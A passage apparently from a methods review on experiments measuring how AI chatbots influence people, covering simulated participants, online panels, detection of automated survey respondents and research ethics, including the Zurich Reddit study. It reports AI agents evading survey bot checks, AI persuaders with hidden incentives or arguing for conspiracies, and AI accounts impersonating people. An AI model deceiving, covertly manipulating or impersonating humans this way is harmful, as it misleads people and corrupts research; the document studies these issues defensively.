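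Some human data can make such a simulation more useful. With the tactics prompt, the rate with real people was 47% of the simulated rate. Multiplying the simulated rate for the covert goal, 22.3%, by that ratio gives 10.5%, which is much closer to the true rate of 8.8%. It is unknown whether the same correction would work for another model or topic.

The simulation also included a neutral assistant, which the human experiment lacked, and it exposed no real people to manipulation. But the table covers only what Gemini wrote, so it doesn't show whether simulated participants changed their minds as often as real ones.

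### Language models as players in economic games

Researchers have studied how well language models imitate people in economic games. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) identifies two themes in earlier work: models' answers can resemble people's in aggregate, but the answers vary less as models become more capable.

A common measure of realism can hide that lack of variation. It is based on how often a model's answer is more typical of people than a randomly chosen person's answer. Suppose that 50% of people give away half their money, 30% give nothing and 20% give a tenth. A model that always gives half wins 50% of the time, because ties don't count as wins. A second randomly chosen person would win only 31% of the time (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2). The model therefore scores higher than a real person would, although it never produces the answers that half of people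 give.

*Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) covers five classic games, including the dictator game. Several language models scored higher than real people on typicality, but their answers clustered too closely around the most common human choice.

The problem was worse when the researchers used a survey about how American households would respond to a 10% rise or fall in earnings. They gave the models details of 1,000 real households, such as age, education and income. Seven of the nine versions they tested matched the distribution of human answers less closely than an even split across the seven options would have.

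For experiments on AI, it matters most whether simulated people respond to changed conditions as real people do. Saxena and colleagues tested this with data from applicants for a call-centre job, who chose between a standard office job and one with a different arrangement, such as working from home. As the difference in pay changed, the share of applicants choosing each job shifted gradually, whereas the language models tended to switch abruptly from one job to the other.

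Abrupt switching can badly distort an estimated effect. Suppose 60% of people choose to work from home when it means a pay cut of $1 an hour, and 50% do when the cut is $2. The true effect of the larger cut is a fall of 10 percentage points. A model that switches at $1.50 would show a fall from 100% to zero, while one that switches at $3 would show no change.

The models also simulated too little inattention. An estimated 25% to 30% of the real applicants chose at random, compared with under 10% for nearly all the models. Saxena and colleagues removed this inattention before comparing choices. Leaving it out of a simulation can exaggerate effects. If a chatbot changes attentive people's choices by 20 points and a quarter of participants choose at random, the measured effect will be only 15 points.

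Saxena and colleagues got more realistic variation from decision models, a newer kind of AI that assigns a probability to each option it is given. The four strongest matched the spread of human choices better than the language models did in all three settings, though they were worse at identifying the most typical choice in the games. Since decision models don't write text, they could not play the human side of a chat, but they might be able to predict a person's choice from its transcript.

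Predicting individuals is even harder. In *Pay What LLM Wants*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2025) gave three older models, including GPT-4o, detailed profiles of 522 Koreans in their thirties. The models predicted whether each person would attend a concert and an art exhibition, and how much they would pay if they could name their own price. The models got every answer right for fewer than 5% of people. They did better at predicting whether a characteristic went with paying more or less, and were right for 55% to 86% of characteristics. The people's answers were hypothetical, so even perfect predictions would not have shown what they would really pay.

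### Fitting a simulation to human data

Researchers can adjust a simulation until it matches an earlier experiment, but a match doesn't show that it will predict a new one. *General Social Agents* (2025) illustrates this with a $20 dictator game in which eight people give $6, $6, $7, $7, $8, $8, $9 and $9. Simulated people told to pick a random whole number from 6 to 9 would reproduce that pattern on average. That instruction contains nothing about why people give, so it wouldn't help predict what they would do in a game with other rules.

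Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, tested simulations on new rules and new people. They used another language model to score how earlier participants had behaved, such as how sharply they cut their contributions after others refused to contribute, and gave the resulting profiles to the model playing the game.

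The three kinds of game were a public goods game, in which people contribute to a shared fund; a negotiation in which three people trade chips; and a game in which players request a number and can earn a bonus that depends on the other player's request. On the scale below, 0 means no better than an uninformed guess and 100 means as close to the human results as another sample of people would be.

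| Description given to the simulated player | Public goods | Three-person trading | Number requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | 40.5 | 12.2 |
| The most useful single feature | 65.5 | 77.5 | 73.5 |
| Every feature found in the person's record | 62.5 | 53.1 | 70.8 |

One well-chosen feature greatly improved the simulations, and adding the rest gave no clear benefit. General descriptions of people helped much less; in the public goods game, three collections of them scored between −8.7 and 18.6. Using features learned from one kind of game sometimes made predictions for another kind less accurate than they were with no description.

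The human data behind these results appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models are unlikely to have memorized it. This is an advantage over Saxena and colleagues' tests, which used classic games whose results were already public. But the gains depended on a lot of human data, including 3,691 records of people playing public goods games. The scores for the number-request game also combine different payment rules, so a simulation could get the overall mix of requests right while matching requests to the wrong rules.

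None of these studies had the simulated player consult a chatbot before deciding. A simulation that scored 100 in a public goods game might be much easier or much harder to persuade than a person. To check, researchers would have to simulate an experiment like Conlon and Schwardmann's and compare the change in choices with the human result, preferably using a model that could not have learned that result in training.

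### Promising a model money

Vernon Smith's method requires participants to want the payment, but a language model playing a role has no known use for money. The promise of payment is part of the text it responds to, and nobody gains or loses money because of its choices.

Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, tested such promises on 23 models. They gave the models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, including adding numbers, counting zeros and solving small sudoku puzzles. In some prompts they offered money for each correct answer, and in some they told the model to behave like a human participant. Neither had a detectable effect on performance.

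That alone doesn't prove that a promise can never affect a model. The models solved four of the tasks at least 90% of the time without a promise, which left little room to improve. The researchers had also set a high level of reasoning effort for the models that allowed it. But accuracy was only 25% on the sudoku puzzles and 27% on counting zeros, so there was room to improve on those tasks.

A promise of payment could also change a model's answer without giving the model a stake in the outcome. People give away more when the money is imaginary, and a model trained on text about such experiments might reproduce that difference. Its answer would then be a prediction of what a paid person would do. The prediction could be accurate, but researchers would have to test paid people to find out, especially when the experiment involves a kind of advice that nobody has studied.

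Researchers could test this directly by running the same task with paid participants, unpaid participants and simulations of both groups. A simulation that matched only the unpaid group would be a cheap substitute for a questionnaire but not for a paid experiment.

### Dividing the work

Model-only tests are best for covering many models and messages quickly. Conlon and Schwardmann used about 5,000 chats with each chatbot, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.1 SD between two chatbots' effects on polarization. Testing 54 models this way would take about 270,000 chats with people, whereas the model-only test took 60 replies per model.

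Researchers can then use human experiments to check how well the scores predict effects on people. They could pick a few models with low, middling and high scores, predict each one's effect and test the predictions. If the predictions held, the scores would be a reasonable guide to the effects of models with scores in between. If two models with the same score had different effects, the score would be missing something, and researchers could compare the transcripts to find out what. A model that scored outside the tested range would need its own experiment.

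Simulated participants are most useful before the human experiment. They can reveal confusing instructions, expose replies that would be unsafe to show people, and help researchers decide which versions of a chatbot to compare. Saxena and colleagues cite evidence that language models can predict the effects of treatments in experiments published after their training ended. Such forecasts could help researchers choose what to test, but they would still need to check any surprising ones with people.

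Researchers have to repeat this calibration as models change. A new chatbot may offer the same share of supporting arguments but better information, which would change its effect without changing its score. Saxena and colleagues also warn that the most advanced models often behave more rationally than people in economic tests, so using a newer model to play the participant could make a simulation less realistic. Researchers can avoid that by keeping the old model as the participant while they test new chatbots, but they will still need new human data to learn whether people respond to those chatbots in the same way.

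## Who takes part

When researchers need new human data, they usually recruit through an online panel, a pool of people who have signed up to take part in studies for pay. Who signs up can affect the results. Because language models can now fill in surveys, researchers also have to check that their participants are people.

### Where participants come from

Panels such as Prolific can quickly supply hundreds of adults who are used to online forms and willing to work for roughly £9 to £12 an hour. Regular members have often taken part in many studies, so some will recognize a dictator game. Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023), in *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, found that people on Prolific and CloudResearch were more likely to pass attention checks and give meaningful answers than undergraduates or people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk) or Qualtrics.

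University students are younger than most people and more used to tests, but they can come to a laboratory, where researchers can see their screens. A bonus that is large relative to participants' incomes also costs less when those incomes are low, as in the Nairobi experiments.

A "nationally representative" sample can mean two things. In a probability sample, researchers draw addresses or phone numbers at random and try to recruit whoever they reach. More often, a panel company fills quotas from its own members until the group matches the country on a few characteristics, usually age, sex and race.

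Professionals are the right participants when the question is about their work, such as fundraising, financial advice or causal inference. But they are scarce and expensive: the charity experiment, for example, had 18 canvassers, who earned £140 an hour.

### What matching leaves out

Conlon and Schwardmann used a sample that matched the US population on age, sex and race, but 58.7% of their participants had a college degree, compared with 33.6% of US adults. If, for example, a chat narrowed the gap between people with opposite leanings by 0.30 SD among graduates and 0.10 SD among everyone else, the average effect would be 0.22 SD in the sample but 0.17 SD in the whole population.

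Researchers can correct for education by giving more weight to participants without degrees, but they can't correct for traits they haven't measured, such as curiosity or the patience to read instructions. Both probably affect who joins a panel.

In *Testing the Waters* (2021), the economists Erik Snowberg and Leeat Yariv tested how much the choice of participants matters by giving the same paid questions to almost all the undergraduates at one university, a representative sample of Americans and a group of MTurk workers. Average behaviour differed between the groups, but the relationships between behaviours were similar, so a researcher studying whether cautious people are also less generous could have used any of the three groups. The students' answers were less noisy than those of the other two groups.

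Noise makes the same effect look smaller in standard deviation (SD) units. A chat that raises gifts by 20 cents has an effect of 0.20 SD if gifts have an SD of $1, but 0.16 SD in a noisier participant pool where the SD is $1.25.

Experience with AI may matter too. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, chats moved people who used AI at least weekly further towards the middle than they moved other people (p = 0.02). Frequent users may be better at getting useful information from a chatbot, but nobody assigned them to use AI often, so they may also differ in age, education or interest in the tasks. A sample with many frequent users suits a study of people who already ask chatbots for advice, but it is a poor guide to what would happen if everyone else started doing so.

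### India, the United Kingdom and the United States

The largest comparison between countries comes from Google DeepMind's manipulation studies, which included 3,749 people in the US, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India. Akbulut and colleagues compared India with each of the other two countries on 12 outcomes and found a significant difference in 22 of the 24 comparisons. Most comparisons between the US and the UK showed no significant difference.

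Indian participants were more likely than the others to act on their final opinion in the policy and health tasks, whether the action was free, such as signing a petition, or cost them part of their bonus. But they were less likely to strengthen their first opinion in those tasks. They can't simply have been easier to persuade, because that should have raised both figures.

These comparisons also don't show that the AI had a different effect in India. Akbulut and colleagues combined everyone in each country, including the third of participants who had only read cards. Suppose 25% of Indian participants donate after reading cards and 30% after a chat, while in the UK the figures are 5% and 10%. Indians would donate far more often, but the chat would add 5 percentage points in both countries. To find out whether the AI's effect differs, researchers need to compare the gap between chat and cards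 across countries.

Several things besides nationality could explain the different rates:

- **Topics.** Indians discussed farm subsidies, a national minimum wage and the rights of gig workers. None of these topics appeared in the US or UK studies. The Indian investment funds also had different expected gains and losses.
- **Stakes.** The bonus in the policy task was $3, £3 or ₹180. At market exchange rates, ₹180 was worth about $2, but it bought several times as much in India as $2 does in the US. Measured by local prices, Indians gave up more when they donated, so the size of the bonus probably doesn't explain why they donated more often.
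- **Instructions.** In the finance task, American and British participants read that they could lose half of the extra money if they invested it. Indian participants read that they could lose "part or all" of it, although the table of payouts showed a loss of half for everyone.
- **Language.** The Indian materials appear in the paper in English. If participants read them in English, the study left out most Indians, and many of those who took part were using a second language. If they read a translation, its wording could have affected their answers.
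- **Recruitment.** Participants came from crowd-working platforms, and different staff helped to collect the data in India. People who do such work in India may differ from the general population in other ways than their American and British counterparts do.

People in different countries may also differ in how readily they agree to a researcher's request. That would fit the Indian results, since people can agree to sign a petition or donate without changing their opinion. Giving people in all three countries the same fictional policy, with bonuses of equal local value, would rule out several of these explanations.

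### Automated respondents

Until recently, researchers could assume that a participant who gave sensible, consistent answers was a person. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) tests that assumption with a program that completes surveys using OpenAI's o4-mini. The program takes on a persona with an age, income and education, keeps track of its earlier answers, pauses as if reading and types with occasional mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. It usually declined to answer questions that tested for abilities few people have, such as writing code in an old programming language.

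The program could also identify an experiment's purpose. In a well-known study of public support for military strikes, it did so in 85% to 96% of trials, depending on the version, and it tended to give answers that fitted the hypothesis. Such answers harm an experiment more than random ones would. If 10% of participants were automated, and an AI adviser moved real people by 0.20 SD and automated ones by 1 SD, the measured effect would be 0.28 SD.

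Evidence that a program can complete a survey does not show that many do. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that following a link to one survey is much easier than keeping a believable account on a panel that checks identities and tracks behaviour over time. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

Two later studies estimated how common automated respondents are. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) first gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person to see which ones ordinary people pass. They kept five, which checked for unnatural typing, suspiciously wide knowledge, compliance with instructions hidden in transparent text (two tests) and signs of automated browsing. Only 2.4% of these people failed any of the five, while every commercial AI agent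 given simple instructions failed at least one.

| Source of participants | Failed the typing test | Failed at least one of five tests |
|---|---|---|
| In person | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 37.0% | 41.0% |

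If 2.4% of real people fail and every automated respondent does, about 4% of the Prolific sample and 40% of the MTurk sample were automated. The true shares could be lower, because people who paste text or look up answers can also fail. Each sample had only 76 to 205 respondents, so small differences between platforms could be due to chance. MTurk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

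*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026) found much lower rates. The study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 providers and about 16% of 400 responses from MTurk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* The flagged answers were poor, which suggests they came from older kinds of scripts rather than language models. Prolific funded the study and built its detection tool, which outside researchers can't examine. The study also recruited people with high approval ratings, which may partly explain the lower rates.

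Some responses that look automated come from people. The psychologist Leib Litman, quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, traced apparent bots to people abroad who spoke little English and wanted the payment.

The cost of automation may not protect panels for long. An expert who knew all of Zhang and colleagues' tests built an agent that none of them caught, but it cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. Less careful agents cost much less. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, ran nine agents through a survey that had paid people £0.75. Three ran on the researchers' own computer for the price of electricity, and the others cost between $0.04 and $1.81 per survey. Every agent failed at least one check, but no single check caught all nine.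 For example, two were always caught pasting text, while the three local ones never pasted but always followed a hidden instruction. Written answers distinguished agents from people better than timing or ratings did.

Researchers therefore need several kinds of check, including at least one question that participants answer in their own words. In an experiment on AI advice, they should also run these checks before assigning people to groups. Only the AI group types chat messages, so excluding people because of how they typed in the chat would remove automated respondents from that group but leave them in the control group, and the two groups would no longer be comparable.

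### When the control group secretly uses AI

A real person can also keep a chatbot open in another window, and Zhang and colleagues warn that their tests may not detect this. Westwood cites a 2024 survey in which 34.3% of Prolific participants reported using AI to answer open-ended questions. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study in which 45% of participants copied text, pasted text or both while answering one such question. This doesn't prove that they used AI, but one answer included the phrase "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do".

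This is a particular problem for experiments that compare people with and without AI. Suppose that advice from a chatbot changes a choice by 0.20 SD, and that a quarter of the control group secretly consults a similar chatbot. The control group's average then moves by 0.05 SD, so the experiment measures an effect of only 0.15 SD. In general, if the true effect is *E* and a share *c* of the control group uses AI, the measured effect is

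*E* × (1 − *c*).

Detecting the smaller effect also takes nearly 80% more participants. If a fifth of Conlon and Schwardmann's control decisions had involved a similar chatbot, the true effect on polarization would have been −0.27 SD instead of −0.216 SD. Their estimate of the difference between the ordinary and the more sycophantic chatbot doesn't depend on the control group, but it would shrink if people in both groups also consulted another chatbot.

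Payment can make the problem worse, because a chatbot can work out the answer to the marble task and a $3 prize for accuracy also gives people a reason to ask one. They have less reason to cheat in the giving task. Hidden AI use could therefore make a chatbot seem less helpful in objective tasks than it is, with little effect on the results of subjective tasks.

Asking people not to use AI helps only partly. Rilla and colleagues cite a study by Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues in which up to 24% of workers used a language model after being asked not to. Researchers can also block pasting, show instructions as images or record when someone leaves the page, but a participant with a phone can get around all of these. Supervising people in a laboratory or on a video call is more reliable but costs more. A cheaper option is to ask people afterwards whether they used AI, promise that the answer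 won't affect their pay, and use the reported share as a rough estimate of *c*.

### Doubts about a partner

People may suspect they are talking to an AI even when they are not. In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, only 60% of the human advisers and 64% of the people they advised believed they were talking to a person. Everyone who talked to ChatGPT correctly believed it was an AI.

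Participants' doubts about whether an adviser is human weaken any comparison between human and AI advice that depends on that belief. If believing that an adviser is human raised trust by 1 point, and 64% of participants believed it, average trust would rise by only 0.64 points.

Maier and colleagues ran an extra analysis of only the believers. The main results held, but the two kinds of adviser no longer differed significantly in how annoying or exaggerated people found them or in how much people said they had changed their minds. This analysis doesn't fully solve the problem. People who believed their adviser was human may have had a chattier adviser or been more trusting to begin with, so they are no longer a random group. Some of the doubters may also have been right, if their adviser was copying replies from a chatbot.

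The same suspicion could affect games in which participants share money. Someone who thinks the stranger in a dictator game is a program has little reason to give it anything. Researchers can ask participants about this at the end of a study, or let them see or hear each other briefly, though this makes them less anonymous.

### Who is missing

Adult panels exclude children and teenagers, many of whom use chatbots. People in a crisis, such as a mental illness or a sudden debt, rarely fill in surveys, and researchers often screen them out to protect them. A chatbot's advice may matter most to people in a crisis.

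The very wealthy are missing because a $3 bonus gives them almost no reason to think about a task, and a bonus large enough to interest them would use up most research budgets. Panels also miss people who lack reliable internet access, read the survey's language poorly or have no time for such work.

A larger sample doesn't fix these gaps. Akbulut and colleagues' 10,101 participants allow a more precise estimate than 1,000 would, but only for the kind of people who join crowd-working platforms. To reach people who don't, researchers would have to recruit through schools, clinics, banks or the post, and would probably have to accept smaller samples.

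## Deception, consent and exposure to harm

Recruiting suitable people helps only if they believe what the researchers tell them, including the promise of payment. Economists therefore strictly prohibit lying to participants. Psychologists allow it under certain conditions, and researchers from both fields now run experiments on AI.

### Why economists don't lie to participants

Gneezy (2026), in *Experimental methods*, traces the rule against deception to Vernon Smith, who later wrote that his real reason for it was that deception is immoral. His practical reason was that payment can't influence people who don't believe they will be paid. The psychologist Sidney Siegel, whose work inspired Smith, had warned that students were so used to experimental hoaxes that they might not trust a promise of money.

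Lying to participants can make an experiment more convenient for the researcher who does it, but it can also harm other researchers, whose participants later doubt their instructions. Editors of the field's leading journal reject papers that use deception.

Hertwig and Ortmann (2001), in *Experimental practices in economics*, list this ban on deception among four practices that separate economics from psychology. The American Psychological Association allows deception only when researchers have no effective honest alternative. Researchers must then explain the deception to participants as early as they can (debriefing) and let them withdraw their data. Debriefing is fairer to participants, but it also teaches them that experimenters sometimes lie.

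The evidence that this lesson spoils later experiments is mixed. Ortmann and Hertwig (2001), in *The Costs of Deception*, reviewed psychological research and concluded that people who have experienced deception become suspicious, which probably changes some people's decisions. They found little evidence that a reputation for deception has the same effect, but still recommended keeping the ban. Jamison, Karlan and Schechter (2008), in *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, deceived some participants, told them so and invited them to a later study. The deceived participants were significantly less likely to return, and many of those who did behaved differently.

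Economists can protect the reputation of their own laboratory, but online they share participants with other researchers. According to *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions*, 87% of people on Prolific had agreed to take part in studies that might deceive them. A researcher who doesn't deceive participants may struggle to convince them of that. Maier and colleagues told all participants that their experiment involved no deception, yet more than a third of those with a human adviser doubted that the adviser was human.

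Gneezy would keep the strict rule against deception in physical laboratories and adopt a weaker one online that bans false statements but tolerates some misleading ones. He also mentions the possibility of an online laboratory with strict rules known to all participants. This arrangement would suit paid experiments on AI better, because they depend on participants believing the stated payoffs.

### False statements and missing information

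A true statement can mislead. In Gneezy's example, a 58-year-old man tells a stranger that his age is closer to 50 than to 40. He hasn't lied, but the stranger may conclude that he is in his late forties.

Researchers can't tell participants everything without affecting the results. *Deception in Experiments* (Hertwig and Ortmann, 2008) describes a consensus that deliberately giving participants false information is deception, while withholding the hypothesis or the range of experimental conditions is not. *Experimental Economics' Inconsistent Ban* (Hersch, 2015) criticizes how economists apply their rule against deception, because they still publish studies whose instructions are misleading but not strictly false.

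Conlon and Schwardmann told participants that the chatbots might differ, but did not say how or name the models. They made no false promises about payment and used real people where they could have invented them. In one task, participants decided whether to reveal a number to someone who had to guess it. The researchers gave 4% of participants a surprise extra task as the guesser, so these decisions affected a real person.

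Hackenburg and colleagues, like Leib and colleagues, left some participants unsure whether a person or an AI had written the words they read.

Some omissions are more serious. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), participants discussed a fictional everyday problem with an AI that had a hidden incentive. They knew they were talking to an AI, and the consent form warned them that the researchers would not describe every detail of the study in advance. But any user would want to know about the incentive. The researchers revealed it afterwards and asked participants how wrong they thought it was. A useful test for such omissions is whether people would still have agreed to take part if they had known.

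Cheng and colleagues falsely told some participants that a person had written advice that came from an AI. Akbulut and colleagues also misled participants about what would happen to their money.

### Invented charities and a market replay that never ran

In the policy task, Akbulut and colleagues led participants to believe they were working with local non-profits, which the researchers had made up. They stopped participants from leaving the browser window so that nobody could look up the organizations. In the finance and health tasks, participants thought they were testing new AI platforms. Those who invested their extra dollar expected a "Historical Market Replay" to double, preserve or halve it, but no replay took place. At the end, participants watched a video, read an explanation and had to take a quiz about it.

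Akbulut and colleagues call this experiment incentive-compatible, which is defensible if participants believed the story, because people respond to the payoffs they expect. Someone who is sure that giving away 40% of her £3 bonus will cost her £1.20 and help a charity will make the same choice whether or not the charity exists. But this means the measure stops working if participants suspect they are being deceived.

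Doubt could raise or lower donations. Suppose a participant values giving £1 to a real charity as much as having £1.20 herself, so she gives the pound. If she thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the charity is fake, the gift is worth only 90p to her and she keeps the money. But if she suspects that the researchers will pay her the full bonus whatever she clicks, she may give it all away, since giving would cost her nothing.

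Doubt may also differ between the groups. A chatbot that answers detailed questions about a fund could make the platform seem more genuine than a set of cards does. People might then invest more because they believe the cover story, even if the chatbot hasn't improved their opinion of the fund. Akbulut and colleagues tested whether participants understood the investment task, but this doesn't show whether they believed the cover story.

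Some of this deception was easier to avoid than the rest. A real supplement could have side effects, so the researchers had good reason to invent one. But Maier and colleagues, like Hackenburg and colleagues, used real charities. A real market replay would also have been cheap, since doubling a participant's money would have cost at most an extra £1. Researchers can even use an invented fund honestly if they tell participants that it is invented and that a computer will draw its return from stated odds. The pretence about the replay is therefore hard to justify under the psychologists' own rule.

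### Exposing people to a trait that may harm them

Researchers who suspect that a trait is harmful have to limit the harm they might cause by testing it. This is fairly easy when the risk is losing money. In Akbulut and colleagues' finance task, the worst outcome participants could expect was losing half of an extra £1 that the researchers had given them.

Emotional harm is harder to limit. Kirk and colleagues obtained ethics committee approval and participants' informed consent, and monitored their welfare throughout the four weeks. The exposure was also close to ordinary life, since 33% of participants had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the previous year. Even so, participants became sadder about their conversations ending, mostly in the last week, partly because the study's end meant losing daily access.

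Monitoring can identify a participant in acute distress, but it is less likely to reveal a rise of a few points on a 100-point scale, which shows up only when researchers compare groups. In a long study, someone independent could compare the groups while the study is running and stop it if one version is clearly doing harm. Researchers also have to protect what people tell the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues' participants reported feeling fairly comfortable sharing personal information, averaging 68 out of 100.

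Participants must be free to withdraw, but a study can underestimate harm if distressed people leave. If 10 out of 100 people become distressed and five of them withdraw, five of the remaining 95 are distressed, so the rate appears to be about 5% instead of 10%. In Kirk and colleagues' studies, 89% of people finished the four-week trial and 87% finished the single-session study, so the longer exposure doesn't seem to have driven many people away. Asking people why they left would show whether the chatbot was the reason.

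Payment affects this freedom too. A fair hourly wage compensates people for their time, but a large bonus for finishing gives someone who needs the money a reason to stay when she would rather stop. The large bonus in the Nairobi experiments was unobjectionable because the puzzles were harmless, but the same sum would be hard to refuse if the study were distressing. Researchers can reduce the pressure by giving anyone who stops because of distress the full payment, including the bonus.

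### What debriefing can undo

Even a clear correction may not restore someone's earlier beliefs. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), an AI deliberately argued for conspiracy theories. Participants read beforehand that information in the study might be inaccurate, and everyone who heard the false arguments completed a structured corrective debriefing before leaving.

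Corrections are easiest when the subject is fictional. Once someone learns that a supplement doesn't exist, it matters little whether she still likes it. But Akbulut and colleagues' policy task concerned real proposals. A participant could pass the final quiz, knowing that the chatbot was meant to persuade her, and still hold the opinion she had formed from talking to it.

Researchers sometimes don't yet know the correct answers when they debrief participants. After the quiz in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, the researchers told participants who their persuader had been and gave them the correct answers to all but the forecasting questions. They ran the experiment on 10 February 2025 and collected the outcomes for those questions two weeks later.

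It is hard to predict how long an uncorrected belief will last. The effect of Hackenburg and colleagues' AI persuaders had mostly faded after about ten months, but in the small study of moral judgements, the chatbot's influence was larger after two weeks than right after the chats. To test a debriefing, researchers should measure the belief again right after the debriefing and some weeks later, and compare it with the beliefs of people who never heard the false claims.

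Hilbig and Thielmann (2021), in *On the (Mis)Use of Deception in Web-Based Research*, point out that online participants who close the browser early miss the debriefing, including the explanation and the chance to withdraw their data. If the deception comes before they leave, researchers need another way to reach them, such as a message through the panel.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

All these safeguards depend on people knowing they are in a study. Between November 2024 and March 2025, members of r/ChangeMyView were studied without their knowledge. On this Reddit forum, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it and award a symbol called a delta to comments that change their mind. Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, describes how a team from the University of Zurich joined these debates through dozens of accounts without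 revealing that an AI was writing the comments. According to The Decoder, the team posted 1,783 comments.

In an experiment on Reddit, accounts posting AI-generated comments posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers admitted breaking the forum's ban on AI comments and apologized, but defended the experiment. They argued that users had asked for opposing arguments, that disclosure would have made the study unworkable and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. They had also read every comment to make sure it was not harmful.

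The first argument is weaker than it seems, because users had asked for arguments from people who followed the forum's rules, and a story about surviving rape persuades partly because the reader thinks it happened. Screening comments for harmful content did not prevent the harm of inventing such a story. Sara Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell University, also worried that the forum's members might no longer trust that they were talking to people.

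Researchers could also have studied the question without secrecy. The moderators said they were happy to help researchers who approached them first, and OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) later studied covert persuasion without entering an existing community. The study randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups, one of which used a chatbot that covertly argued against their views on an economic policy.

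Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and said the company was considering legal action, according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers*. The moderators said the university's ethics commission gave the principal investigator a formal warning but called the risks minimal and declined to block publication. The researchers later apologized more fully and decided not to publish.

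*How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of the released comments, notes that ethics rules usually focus on consent from individuals, but this experiment may have harmed a community. It suggests that future guidelines may need to forbid researchers from impersonating people in forums like this one, and require them to consult communities and disclose AI authorship.

### University committees and company boards

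The Zurich team had submitted its plan to a university committee. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that the committee called it "exceptionally challenging" in April 2024 and recommended informing participants as much as possible and following Reddit's rules in full. The recommendations were not legally binding. The university says that the lead researcher began the study only after leaving in September. According to moderators quoted by Search Engine Journal, the team also replaced the arguments it had described to the committee with personalized ones without asking for a new review. The committee has since said that it will review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand.

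An internal review board at Google DeepMind, chaired by independent academics, reviewed Akbulut and colleagues' experiments. A company can stop its own employees' research, so such a board could have more control than the Zurich committee had. But the company also sells the model it is testing. It may want a quick evaluation before a release, or prefer not to fund a study that could embarrass it. Outside chairs reduce this conflict of interest but don't remove it, because the company still decides which studies to propose.

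University committees have less commercial interest in the result, but they don't always examine a study closely. A committee at MIT classed the experiments that promoted conspiracy theories as exempt, a category that usually involves lighter review. Hackenburg and colleagues had approval from both an Oxford committee and a board at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Whoever reviews a study, it matters whether researchers must follow the reviewer's decisions and get approval again if they change the plan. Publishing the materials, as Akbulut and colleagues did, lets outsiders judge what the board allowed.

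### Harms too serious to cause deliberately

Good ethics review makes experiments safer but limits what they can show. Akbulut and colleagues write that researchers can't defend causing real harm in an experiment, so they used small apparent losses as an indicator of larger risks. The European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative techniques only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, which an ethical experiment can't produce.

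Rare harms are also hard to detect. If a chatbot trait caused a crisis in one in 10,000 users, a trial with 2,000 people would have about an 82% chance of including no cases. Among a billion users, the same trait would harm 100,000 people. A much larger trial might detect the harm, but only by causing it in some participants, and a responsible committee would stop the trial once the pattern was clear.

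Researchers can sometimes avoid this problem by reducing a harmful trait instead of increasing it. They could recruit people who already use a highly sycophantic or relationship-seeking chatbot and randomly give half of them a milder version. Nobody would receive a worse chatbot because of the study, and if the group with the milder version did better, that would be evidence that the original trait was harming people. But this design can reveal only harms that are still developing or reversible, so it would miss savings already lost or a friendship that had already ended.

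## How far the results carry to consequential decisions and newer models

Because experiments must not seriously harm anyone, they can provide only limited evidence about how AI affects decisions that could cause serious harm. Most of the experiments so far involved a few dollars, a few minutes of chat and a problem the researchers supplied. Newer studies of investors, households and professional analysts come closer to consequential decisions.

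### What a short task leaves out

A participant in Conlon and Schwardmann's savings task has about $3 at stake. Someone investing $50,000 of her own money might think about it for weeks, ask a relative, talk to a chatbot several times and regret the result for years.

These differences could make an experiment overstate or understate the influence of AI. More time gives her more chances to check the advice and the chatbot more chances to repeat it. She knows her own finances better than a problem she has just read, which may make her harder to sway, but a chatbot that can see her accounts also has more information to use than one that knows only which way she leans. She can stop asking for advice if it turns out badly, whereas someone in a single short session seldom finds out how good the advice was.

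Strong feelings are also mostly absent from these experiments. A chatbot may influence someone less by agreeing with them about the stock market than by agreeing with them about their divorce.

### The dispute over laboratories

Economists were arguing about such gaps long before chatbots. Steven Levitt and John List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?*, warned that experiments probably overstate how generous people are. In their model, the satisfaction a person gets from an action *a* is

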